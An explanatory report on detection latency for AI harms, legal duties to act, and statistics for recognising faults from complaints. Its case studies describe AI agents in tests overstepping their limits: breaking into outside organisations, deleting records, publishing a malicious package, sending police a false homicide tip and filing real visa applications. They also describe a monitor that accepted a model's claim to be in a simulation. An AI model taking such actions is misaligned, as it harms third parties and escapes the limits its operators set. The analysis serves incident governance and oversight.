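# How long harm from AI systems goes unnoticed, and when someone must act on it

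## The stages between a first harm and a duty to act

A chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, or a screening program may turn away qualified job applicants, for weeks before anyone who could stop it learns of the problem. Part of the delay is the time it takes someone to notice the harm and trace it to the system. The rest is legal, because a company that knows of a harm does not always have to warn people, fix the system or report the problem. Sometimes, though, a company has one of these duties before it knows of the harm.

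Most cases involve at least two organisations. The *provider* develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. When a hospital buys a diagnostic model, the hospital is the deployer and the firm that sells it is the provider. One company can be both, as when an AI developer runs its own model internally.

### From first harm to action

The *first harm* is the earliest injury or loss that a given failure causes, whether or not anyone notices it. Investigators can often date it only by working back through *signals*. A signal is any observable trace of a harm, even one that goes unread for months. Examples include a complaint, a log entry, a news story, or a flag from a classifier (a program that sorts a model's inputs and outputs into acceptable and suspect).

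*Recognition* comes when someone able to stop the harm understands that the system is causing it. A patient's realisation that a chatbot misled her does not count, because she cannot withdraw the model. Nor does it count if an engineer reads her complaint but puts it down to a typing error. The time from first harm to recognition is the *detection latency*.

A *duty trigger* is the fact or state of knowledge that obliges someone to act under a given rule. It may be a death, a company's knowledge of a defect, or, under the doctrine of constructive notice, a danger the company would have known about had it taken reasonable care. Laws on AI incidents then add a *reporting clock*, the hours or days a company has to tell an authority. The last stage is *action*, such as switching the system off, fixing it or warning its users. A report may satisfy the law, but the harm continues until somebody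 changes the system or the way people use it.

Real cases often depart from this order. Testers may see a signal before anyone has come to harm. A provider that retires an old model for commercial reasons may end a harm that nobody ever recognised. A company may also recognise a harm and act on it without any rule requiring it to. Companies use different stages to organise their own work. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), has five: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. That sequence starts before anything has gone wrong and has no separate stage for when a legal duty arises.

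### Who holds the information

The victim is usually the first to feel the loss but often the least able to explain it. A rejected applicant sees a refusal letter, which may not mention that software made the choice. The deployer receives the complaints and knows what was at stake, but only for its own customers. The provider may have logs from thousands of deployers and still never learn what happened after its system gave an answer. Regulators can compare companies, though they depend heavily on what companies and the public send them. Journalists sometimes connect separate complaints before any of the others.

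*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) concludes that no single party can see every potential indicator of harm. It cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Production incidents like these need not injure anyone, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often monitors miss harm to people. They may well miss a larger share of it, because some diffuse harms, the paper notes, leave nothing that a provider or deployer could detect and come to light only if the people affected speak up.

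An organisation can also have evidence of harm without having examined it. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a review prompted by a similar incident at its rival OpenAI. The test instructions had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, which Anthropic blamed on a misunderstanding with the partner that helped run the evaluations. The earliest break-in dated from April, so the evidence had been in the test records for months before anyone searched for it.

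Outsiders who want such records generally have to ask. In a letter to Anthropic about the July disclosures, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested three weeks earlier. Who should be watching for what is itself unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

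### The Philadelphia police tip

One case from 2026 has unusually exact dates. Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms. One of the pages was a Philadelphia Police Department request for tips about an unsolved homicide.

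The model filled in the form at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It wrote as if it were a witness, saying that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic later pointed out that the page contained no description of the killer, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

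| Date (2026) | What happened | Stage | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip | Event and first signals | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs | Recognition | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | Action: notice to the affected party | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes a report | Action: public disclosure | 83 |

The first signals appeared on the night of the submission, which left a trace in both police records and Anthropic's logs. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither organisation knew of it before Anthropic's search in September. On the police side, the tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The 72 days to September 28 are therefore all detection latency. The next nine days are a different kind of delay, because Anthropic now knew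 about the submission while the police were still unaware of it.

In its statement, the department objected to both delays together, calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. But each delay has a different remedy. If Anthropic had called the police on the day it found the tip, they would have heard after 72 days instead of 81. Searching the test logs daily could have eliminated most of those 72 days. The police also objected to the tip itself, and to the company's systems affecting the city's without the city's knowledge. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that it had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

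Two of the stages, including the first harm, are hard to find in this timeline. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and no detective appears to have spent time on the tip. It is safer to treat July 18 as the date when harm became possible. Anthropic would have taken just as long to find out if the tip had reached an investigator the next morning.

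No AI incident law obviously triggered a duty to act here either. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable models, requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and a false tip that went to spam does not easily fit that definition. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that after Anthropic's disclosures, a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Voluntary federal guidance followed within days. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) confirms that Anthropic had told the police before publishing its disclosures.

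### What a day of delay costs

For a system in steady use, the cost of delay is a multiplication:

harms = uses per day × harm rate × days

The harm rate is the share of uses that cause harm, and the days run from the first harm until action ends it. If people use a system a million times a day and one use in 100,000 causes harm, the system causes ten harms a day, or 600 over a 60-day delay. With the Philadelphia intervals, it would cause 720 harms in the 72 days before recognition, then 90 more if the company waited another nine days to act.

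Because the three factors multiply, a rare fault can do as much damage as a common one if it lasts longer. A fault six times rarer than the one above would also cause 600 harms if it ran for 360 days.

The formula assumes constant use. If use grew steadily from nothing to a million a day over the 60 days, the total would be about 300. The formula also counts a wrong refund and a wrong drug dose as one harm each. Finally, it assumes that harms do not cause further harms, which is false when, for example, other databases copy a false record.

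It captures repetition well. Hoefer describes another case from Anthropic's October report, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and some in August. The department processed none of them, but recognizing the problem in May might have prevented the August filings.

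### Negligence, recalls and near misses

Negligence is the part of tort law (the civil law of wrongs and compensation) that covers most careless harm. The claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means that the defendant had to take reasonable care towards people in the claimant's position. Breach means that the defendant failed to take that care. Causation means that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is close enough to hold the defendant legally responsible. Damage means an actual injury or loss, and exposure to a risk is usually not enough.

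Timing matters to both breach and causation. What counts as reasonable care depends on what the company knew, or should have known, at the time. In the example of the 600 harms, if releasing the system was reasonable but a careful company would have recognised the fault and stopped the system by day 20, then failing to stop it caused only the last 400 harms. The date a company recognised a fault is therefore valuable evidence, which gives companies a reason to be wary of recording it. Hoefer observes that a candid incident report, showing when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next failure.

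A recall is the removal or correction of a product already in users' hands. It covers every unit that shares a defect, and the remedy may be a repair, a replacement or a refund. For software, a remote update can sometimes be enough. A manufacturer can start a recall itself, and for many kinds of product a safety authority can order one. A recall is based on a defect or a risk, so it can happen before anyone is hurt and without proof of negligence. Compensation for people already injured is a separate matter.

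A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, while "incident" most often means an event that did. Sidhu and colleagues find that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, defines an AI incident by harm that has occurred, and that the EU's AI Act largely does the same for a "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes "near harm" events. The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA does not use harm as a criterion. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. Such an event counts even if nobody outside the developer is affected, so it can also be a near miss in the ordinary sense. The Philadelphia tip is plausibly both. The guidance defines a control near-miss as an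 event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

None of these definitions fits a *standing harm* well. This is a harm that continues, is small in each case and is spread over many people, with no single event to report. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems includes how to count the harm one model does to many people.

Some duties exist before any harm. The duty of care in negligence already applies while a company is designing and testing a system, although nobody can claim compensation until there is damage. Sidhu and colleagues point out that one clause of SB 53 can make an event reportable before it has hurt anyone. The clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Any delay between a first harm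 and a duty therefore depends on the rule. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involves such a delay because it generally cannot arise until a harm has occurred.

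## How long AI failures have gone unnoticed

Companies that publish an account of a failure usually give the dates it began and was fixed, but less often the date somebody first understood it. In many cases, therefore, the time from start to fix is only an upper limit on the detection latency. Known cases range from under three days for a botched software update to several years for systems that wrongly accused benefit claimants of fraud.

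### Faults in Anthropic's services

In August and September 2025, three faults in the infrastructure that runs Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. The longest, a routing fault, began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for a different kind of request. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it balanced traffic between its servers, which misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

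Those percentages don't show how unevenly the misrouting affected users. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The fault also lasted longer for some customers. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, gives September 4 as the end date, but Anthropic only began to deploy the repair that day, and it did not reach everyone using Claude through Amazon's cloud until September 18.

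Two more faults began while the routing fault was still active. A misconfiguration corrupted some output from the larger models Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between August 25 and August 28, and from Sonnet 4 between August 25 and September 2. A fault in a compiler (software that translates programs into instructions for a chip) degraded some answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between August 26 and September 5.

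Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic started investigating only about three weeks later, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company had found the earlier reports hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

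The mistake is easy to understand, because a language model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so a single bad answer proves little. Complaints about declining quality are also common when nothing has changed. In a post from that August, *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the case notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. A company that hears them constantly learns to discount them. As long as the routing fault affected fewer than one request in a hundred, it could add only a little to the usual volume of complaints. After August 25 the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, and the reports no longer pointed to any single cause.

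Anthropic ended the episode Willison was writing about much faster. Opus 4.1 gave degraded answers for 56.5 hours, from August 25 to August 28, until the company rolled back an update to the software that serves the model. The dates match those of the output corruption in the Opus models, but if this was the same corruption, it went on affecting Sonnet 4 for another five days. A fault that begins abruptly with an update is probably easier to trace than one that starts small. OpenAI likewise withdrew its overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days.

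Much the same thing happened to Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that the company had made on purpose:

- On March 4 it lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before answering, because some users were waiting too long. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug made it happen at every turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
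- On April 16 it told the model to keep its answers short, which hurt the quality of its code. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but neither its staff's own use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. The forgetting bug had passed human and automated code review and several rounds of testing. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with the instruction to be brief. Anthropic saw its effect only after removing lines of the prompt one by one and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting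 reproducible examples.

The change in reasoning effort is unusual because Anthropic knew from its own tests that quality would fall slightly, but did not know that users would mind so much. Monitoring for errors would not have revealed their reaction, since the software was working as intended.

All of these faults reduced quality rather than causing injury. Users lost working time, and Anthropic believes the forgetting bug also made some customers' usage allowances run out too quickly. The two longest faults lasted 30 and 34 days, even though the conditions for detection were unusually good. Many of the users were programmers who relied on the tool, could see the bad output and knew where to complain. Someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad, and has no earlier version to compare it with.

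### AI agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with the date of each warning it received.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. Another alert came on July 5, after an internal service failed. The responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and they shut it down the same day. Testing resumed on July 7. The agents were on the public internet again by July 8, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production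 systems between July 11 and July 13.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On July 16 it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which announced that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Its monitoring uses language models to help sort real signals from noise. Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an autonomous AI system, but not whose it was. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

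OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19, but nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its response to the break-in. OpenAI stopped the evaluations and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21. Its first statement said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI, 2026). According to the dates in the technical report, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion at least three days before OpenAI did.

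Hugging Face recognised that it was under attack within five days of July 11, and OpenAI recognised that its own models were responsible after nine. Nine days is short compared with the other cases here, but OpenAI had held signals of some kind for about eight weeks, and it concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The June 27 alert is the hardest to classify. The staff who handled it knew which evaluation was behind the activity and could have stopped it, but they misjudged how dangerous the activity was. Anthropic, by contrast, lacked information when it handled its early complaints. The July break-in had not yet happened, and stopping OpenAI's run would have looked like interrupting useful research to prevent a harm that might never come.

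OpenAI's announcement prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own models' break-ins. The search took two days, although the evidence had gone unread since April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its test runs on July 23, suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by July 24. It notified the affected organisations on July 27.

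The two victims that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed either. In one incident, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, a model published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's automatic defences caught this part of the attack and removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had run it. Anthropic still learned of the attack only from its own records.

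In September, Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, that the July search had missed. It found the intrusion while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The July search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they had overlooked a set of them. The January intrusion had gone unrecognised for six to eight months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. It found no other case of similar severity.

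Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three intrusions it announced in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught such behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because the model had argued that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this claim. Better monitoring would probably have shortened most of these delays, but a monitor that relies on the model's own account can repeat the model's mistakes.

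Anthropic considers the cases it disclosed in October, including the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, much less serious. Of these cases, the 20 visa applications took the longest to come to light. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. Anthropic told US officials about them in early October, four to five months after the first filing.

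In all of these cases Anthropic acted quickly once it knew. It did the same when contractors at outside firms used a flaw to access its models beyond their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes.

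### Automated accusations of fraud

The longest delays involve older, simpler systems that made or shaped decisions about people. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its fraud detection system, MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported, treated discrepancies as possible fraud and sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer in time, the software could make a finding of fraud without human review. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

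Many claimants had stopped receiving benefits long before and never saw the questionnaire. They often discovered the accusation only when the state began to collect money from them. To each claimant, it looked like a mistake in their own case. Lawyers who represented many claimants could more easily see a pattern. In April 2015, a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone that August, about 22 months after it had started.

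The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these fully automated findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. Counting fraud findings or money recovered would have made the system appear to perform very well. Ending automatic findings did not undo the old ones, and the review of past cases continued until 2017. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often over minor paperwork errors. From 2013 a risk model scored applications and selected some for officials to check, but strict repayment rules and the officials' own suspicions also caused much of the harm. Parents objected and appealed for years, and the authority handled their objections one at a time.

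Several people who did not run the system uncovered the affair. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents at one childminding agency, found that the authority had stopped benefits for a whole group of families in 2014. The National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 of those families in August 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and *RTL Nieuws* and two members of parliament continued to pursue the case from 2018. Families received the first compensation payments in December 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

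One of the authority's own legal advisers wrote in a March 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but the memo became public only in 2020. Whether it counts as recognition depends on who read it, because the adviser could not change the policy herself. People could see that families were suffering well before they could show that the risk model had helped to select them. The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020, seven years after the model came into use, that the tax authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in its risk scoring.

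### The dates side by side

In the table, "by" before a date means that the company or agency had acted on the problem by then, and so must already have recognised it.

| Case | First harm | First signal | Recognition | Fix | Delay before recognition | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing fault | Aug 5, 2025 | Complaints, early August | By Sept 4 | Sept 4–18 | Up to 30 days | Users |
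| Claude output corruption | Aug 25, 2025 | Complaints, August | By Aug 28 (Opus), Sept 2 (Sonnet 4) | Same dates | Up to 8 days | Users |
| Claude compiler fault | Aug 26, 2025 | Complaints, from late August | By Sept 5 | Sept 5 | Up to 10 days | Users |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Complaints, March | By Apr 7 | Apr 7 | Up to 34 days | Users |
| Claude Code, forgetting bug | Mar 26, 2026 | Complaints | By Apr 10 | Apr 10 | Up to 15 days | Users |
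| Claude Code, short answers | Apr 16, 2026 | Complaints | By Apr 20 | Apr 20 | Up to 4 days | Users, then Anthropic's tests |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | Staff sighting, late May | July 20 (OpenAI) | July 20 | 9 days | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | From April 2026 | Test logs, April | July 24 | Tests stopped July 23 | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic |
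| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January 2026 | Test logs, January | August | Tests stopped July 23 | 6–8 months | Anthropic |
| Visa applications | May 2026 (first filing) | Test logs, May | By early October | By Oct 9 | 4–5 months | Anthropic |
| MiDAS, Michigan | From October 2013 | Claimants' protests | By August 2015 | August 2015; review until 2017 | Up to 22 months | Claimants and their lawyers |
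| Dutch childcare benefits | From 2013 (risk model) | Parents' objections | 2017 (treatment), 2020 (model) | Payments from December 2019 | 4–7 years | Parents and their lawyers |

Users found the faults in products within weeks because they could see the output. The intrusions and visa form incidents happened in tests that nobody was monitoring, and the company found most of them when it went back through its logs. In the benefit cases, the people affected knew from the start that something was wrong, and the delay came from how long it took others to believe them.

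### Microsoft's incident records

A dozen cases are too few to show what is typical. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers far more, and is the source of the figure that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The researchers searched Microsoft's internal incident database from June 2020 to February 2024 for incidents that were linked to generative AI services, such as the one through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, or that had words like "GPT" in the title. They found hundreds of thousands and compared them with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Two of the researchers also classified the symptoms, causes and fixes of a smaller group of severe incidents by hand.

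| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Mean time to mitigate (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Microsoft does not allow publication of the real durations, so the last row shows only that generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control. The monitors also missed more of these incidents, leaving people to find them, and a larger share of their alarms were false.

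Part of the gap may exist because the generative AI services were new. Nearly half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software, which detect failed requests, long waits and overloaded machines. These tools record a request as completed even when the model's answer is wrong or useless. Chen and colleagues found that the service returned invalid output without an error in 14.5% of the incidents they classified, and they note that users often identified these incidents. The Claude faults show the same weakness in monitoring.

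Most of the incidents were slow services or failed deployments at one company, and the data end in early 2024. The study records who detected an incident and how long engineers took to mitigate it, but not the time between first harm and recognition. Chen and colleagues also left out incidents that were still active, because their records were incomplete. That was sensible for a study of causes and fixes, but it removes some of the slowest cases.

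### The failures missing from every list

A list of AI failures can include only those that someone has already found. It omits any failure whose delay between start and discovery is longer than the time since it began, and nobody can count these missing failures. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it makes the average delay look shorter than it is.

Suppose ten failures begin at the start of every month. Five take one month to notice and five take 24 months, so the true average delay is 12.5 months. After a year, a list of noticed failures contains 60 fast ones and no slow ones, so the average delay appears to be one month. After three years, the list contains 180 fast failures and 65 slow ones, and the apparent average has risen to about seven months even though no system has become worse. This is still far below the true average.

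The effect is strongest for new technology. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, so an intrusion found in July 2026 could not have gone unnoticed for more than 17 months. Failures in the benefit systems had much more time to go unnoticed, which may partly explain why their delays look so much longer than those of AI agents. The table therefore doesn't show that companies now catch failures faster than governments did a decade ago.

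Some failures will never appear on a list, because a company may delete the logs before anyone searches them, or retire the model. Standing harms are especially likely to be missed this way, since no single victim has lost enough to investigate.

The published cases also leave out many very short delays, because companies rarely publish an account of a fault they caught in ten minutes and journalists rarely write about one. With both very short and very long delays missing, an average taken from the table would mean little. A company can count the short delays from its own records, but it has to search for the long ones.

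For that reason, discoveries tend to follow searches. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, and within three days Anthropic had found three intrusions of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported from its own cybersecurity testing on August 4. Later in August, Anthropic found the January intrusion, the oldest of its four, which its July list had left out. Because Anthropic had looked again, the longest known delay among its intrusions roughly doubled between July and September.

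## How many cases it takes before a harm can be recognised

Even a company that reads every complaint usually has to wait for more than one before it can recognise a harm, because a single complaint rarely proves anything. The wait depends on how often the system causes harm, how many victims report it, and how many similar complaints the company would receive even if the system were harmless.

### The rule of three

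Suppose that each use of a system has a probability p of causing a certain harm, regardless of what happened in other uses. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to be 95% confident of seeing at least one harm needs enough uses to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

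n ≈ 3/p

A harm that occurs once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses to find, and one that occurs once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000.

The same rule shows how large a risk may remain when no harm has been seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication they have not seen in n operations may still have a risk as high as 3/n. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and it holds for n above 30. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can therefore rule out only risks above 3%. Likewise, 10,000 harmless test conversations are compatible with a risk of three harms per 10,000, which is 300 harms a day in a system that handles a million conversations a day. The same arithmetic sets a minimum size for a canary release, in which a small share of users receives a change first.

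All this assumes that the tester notices every harm. Once a system is in public use, that is rarely true.

### When most harms go unreported

The *reporting fraction*, r, is the share of harms that lead to a report reaching someone able to act. Each harm is like a trial that produces a report with probability r, so the same derivation applies. About 3/r harms must occur before a company can be 95% confident of having received at least one report. If r is 1%, that is about 300 harms.

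Traffic and the harm rate affect only how long it takes to reach 300 harms, since neither appears in this formula. A system with a million uses a day and one harm per 100,000 uses reaches 300 harms in 30 days. With 1,000 uses a day, reaching the same number would take 82 years. The first report comes after 100 harms on average, so some companies will receive one before 300. But few companies would recognise a fault from one report. If a company investigates only after five reports, about 915 harms must occur before there is a 95% chance that it has received them.

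Medicine has good evidence on reporting fractions because researchers can compare the drug reactions they find by close monitoring with those that doctors reported to an official scheme. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, so the reporting fraction r was about 6% and 3/r was about 50 harms. In the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, which puts 3/r between about 17 and 150 harms.

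Serious drug reactions were not consistently more likely to be reported. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 80% for the more serious reactions, against 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, it was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which 4% of 674 cases were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, however, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. The share of cases reported in one place may therefore be very different from the share reported in another.

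There are reasons to expect a lower fraction for many AI harms. A patient with a drug reaction at least knows that she took the drug, and her doctor has been trained to suspect it. Someone rejected by a screening program has never used it and may not know it exists. Other harms, including many standing harms, are visible only by comparison. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* that people may not know their treatment was wrong until they can compare it with the experiences of others. A refused loan looks like any other refusal until the applicant learns that similar people were approved. The fraction is probably much higher for faults in a programming tool, because its users see the bad output.

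*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI incident databases cannot measure risk without separate data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents. Self-driving cars are a partial exception, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage, recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12), and shifting one by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant correlation. The state counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, so the gap does not show what fraction of incidents get reported. But press coverage alone would have given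 little indication of when collisions were rising.

### Telling a fault from ordinary complaints

The discussion so far has assumed that every report is about the fault, but a company also receives similar complaints when nothing has changed. This is why Anthropic could not at first tell the reports of August 2025 from normal variation.

Suppose 100 similar complaints arrive on an ordinary day and a new fault adds five. If people complain independently of one another, the ordinary daily count has a standard deviation of √100, or 10, so an extra five is invisible on any one day. Over T days, the fault adds 5T complaints. The standard deviation of the ordinary total grows only with the square root of time, to √(100T) = 10√T. A common standard for taking an excess seriously is three standard deviations:

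5T = 3 × 10√T

√T = 6

T = 36 days

By then the company expects 3,600 ordinary complaints, give or take 60, and the fault should have added 180, just enough to reach the line. The actual count could fall on either side by chance, so a check on day 36 has roughly an even chance of revealing the fault. For a 95% chance, the company would have to wait about 88 days.

With B ordinary complaints and s extra ones per day, the wait in days is T = 9B/s². Halving the extra complaints from five to 2.5 a day quadruples the wait from 36 days to 144. If the company can set aside 90 of the 100 ordinary complaints as clearly about something else, without losing any of the five extra ones, the wait falls from 36 days to less than four.

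The harm done before the problem is recognised depends on the fraction of harms that are reported. If that fraction is 1%, five extra complaints a day mean 500 harms a day, or 18,000 over the 36 days it takes to recognise the problem. A service ten times as large would receive ten times as many complaints, both ordinary and extra, so the problem could be recognised in 3.6 days. But it would also cause 5,000 harms a day, so the total would again be 18,000.

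Real complaints often cluster after a news story or an outage, and if this doubles the standard deviation, the 36-day wait becomes 144 days. A wrong baseline is worse, because waiting does not correct it. If the number of users grows by 5%, complaints will rise from 100 to 105 a day without any fault. Companies can avoid this error by counting complaints per use. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of self-driving incidents reported in the press was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles fell, though the decline was not statistically significant.

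### Checking the data again and again

A company would check its complaints every day or every week, rather than once after 36 days, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose it tests each week's complaints separately and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. In a year without any fault, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. If the company tests the running total instead, the chance still grows with each check, but more slowly, because each total shares most of its complaints with the one before.

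Sequential tests solve this by using thresholds that allow for all the looks. The original method is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in 1945. For the complaints example, it would work as follows:

1. The analyst chooses two hypotheses in advance: 100 complaints a day (no fault) and 105 a day (a fault).
2. Each day, the analyst calculates how probable that day's count would be under each hypothesis, and divides the probability under "fault" by the probability under "no fault". A day with 110 complaints gives a ratio of 1.44, and a day with 95 gives 0.69.
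3. The analyst multiplies the daily ratios together.
4. If the product rises above an upper limit, the analyst declares a fault. If it falls below a lower limit, the analyst concludes that there is none. In between, the test continues for another day.

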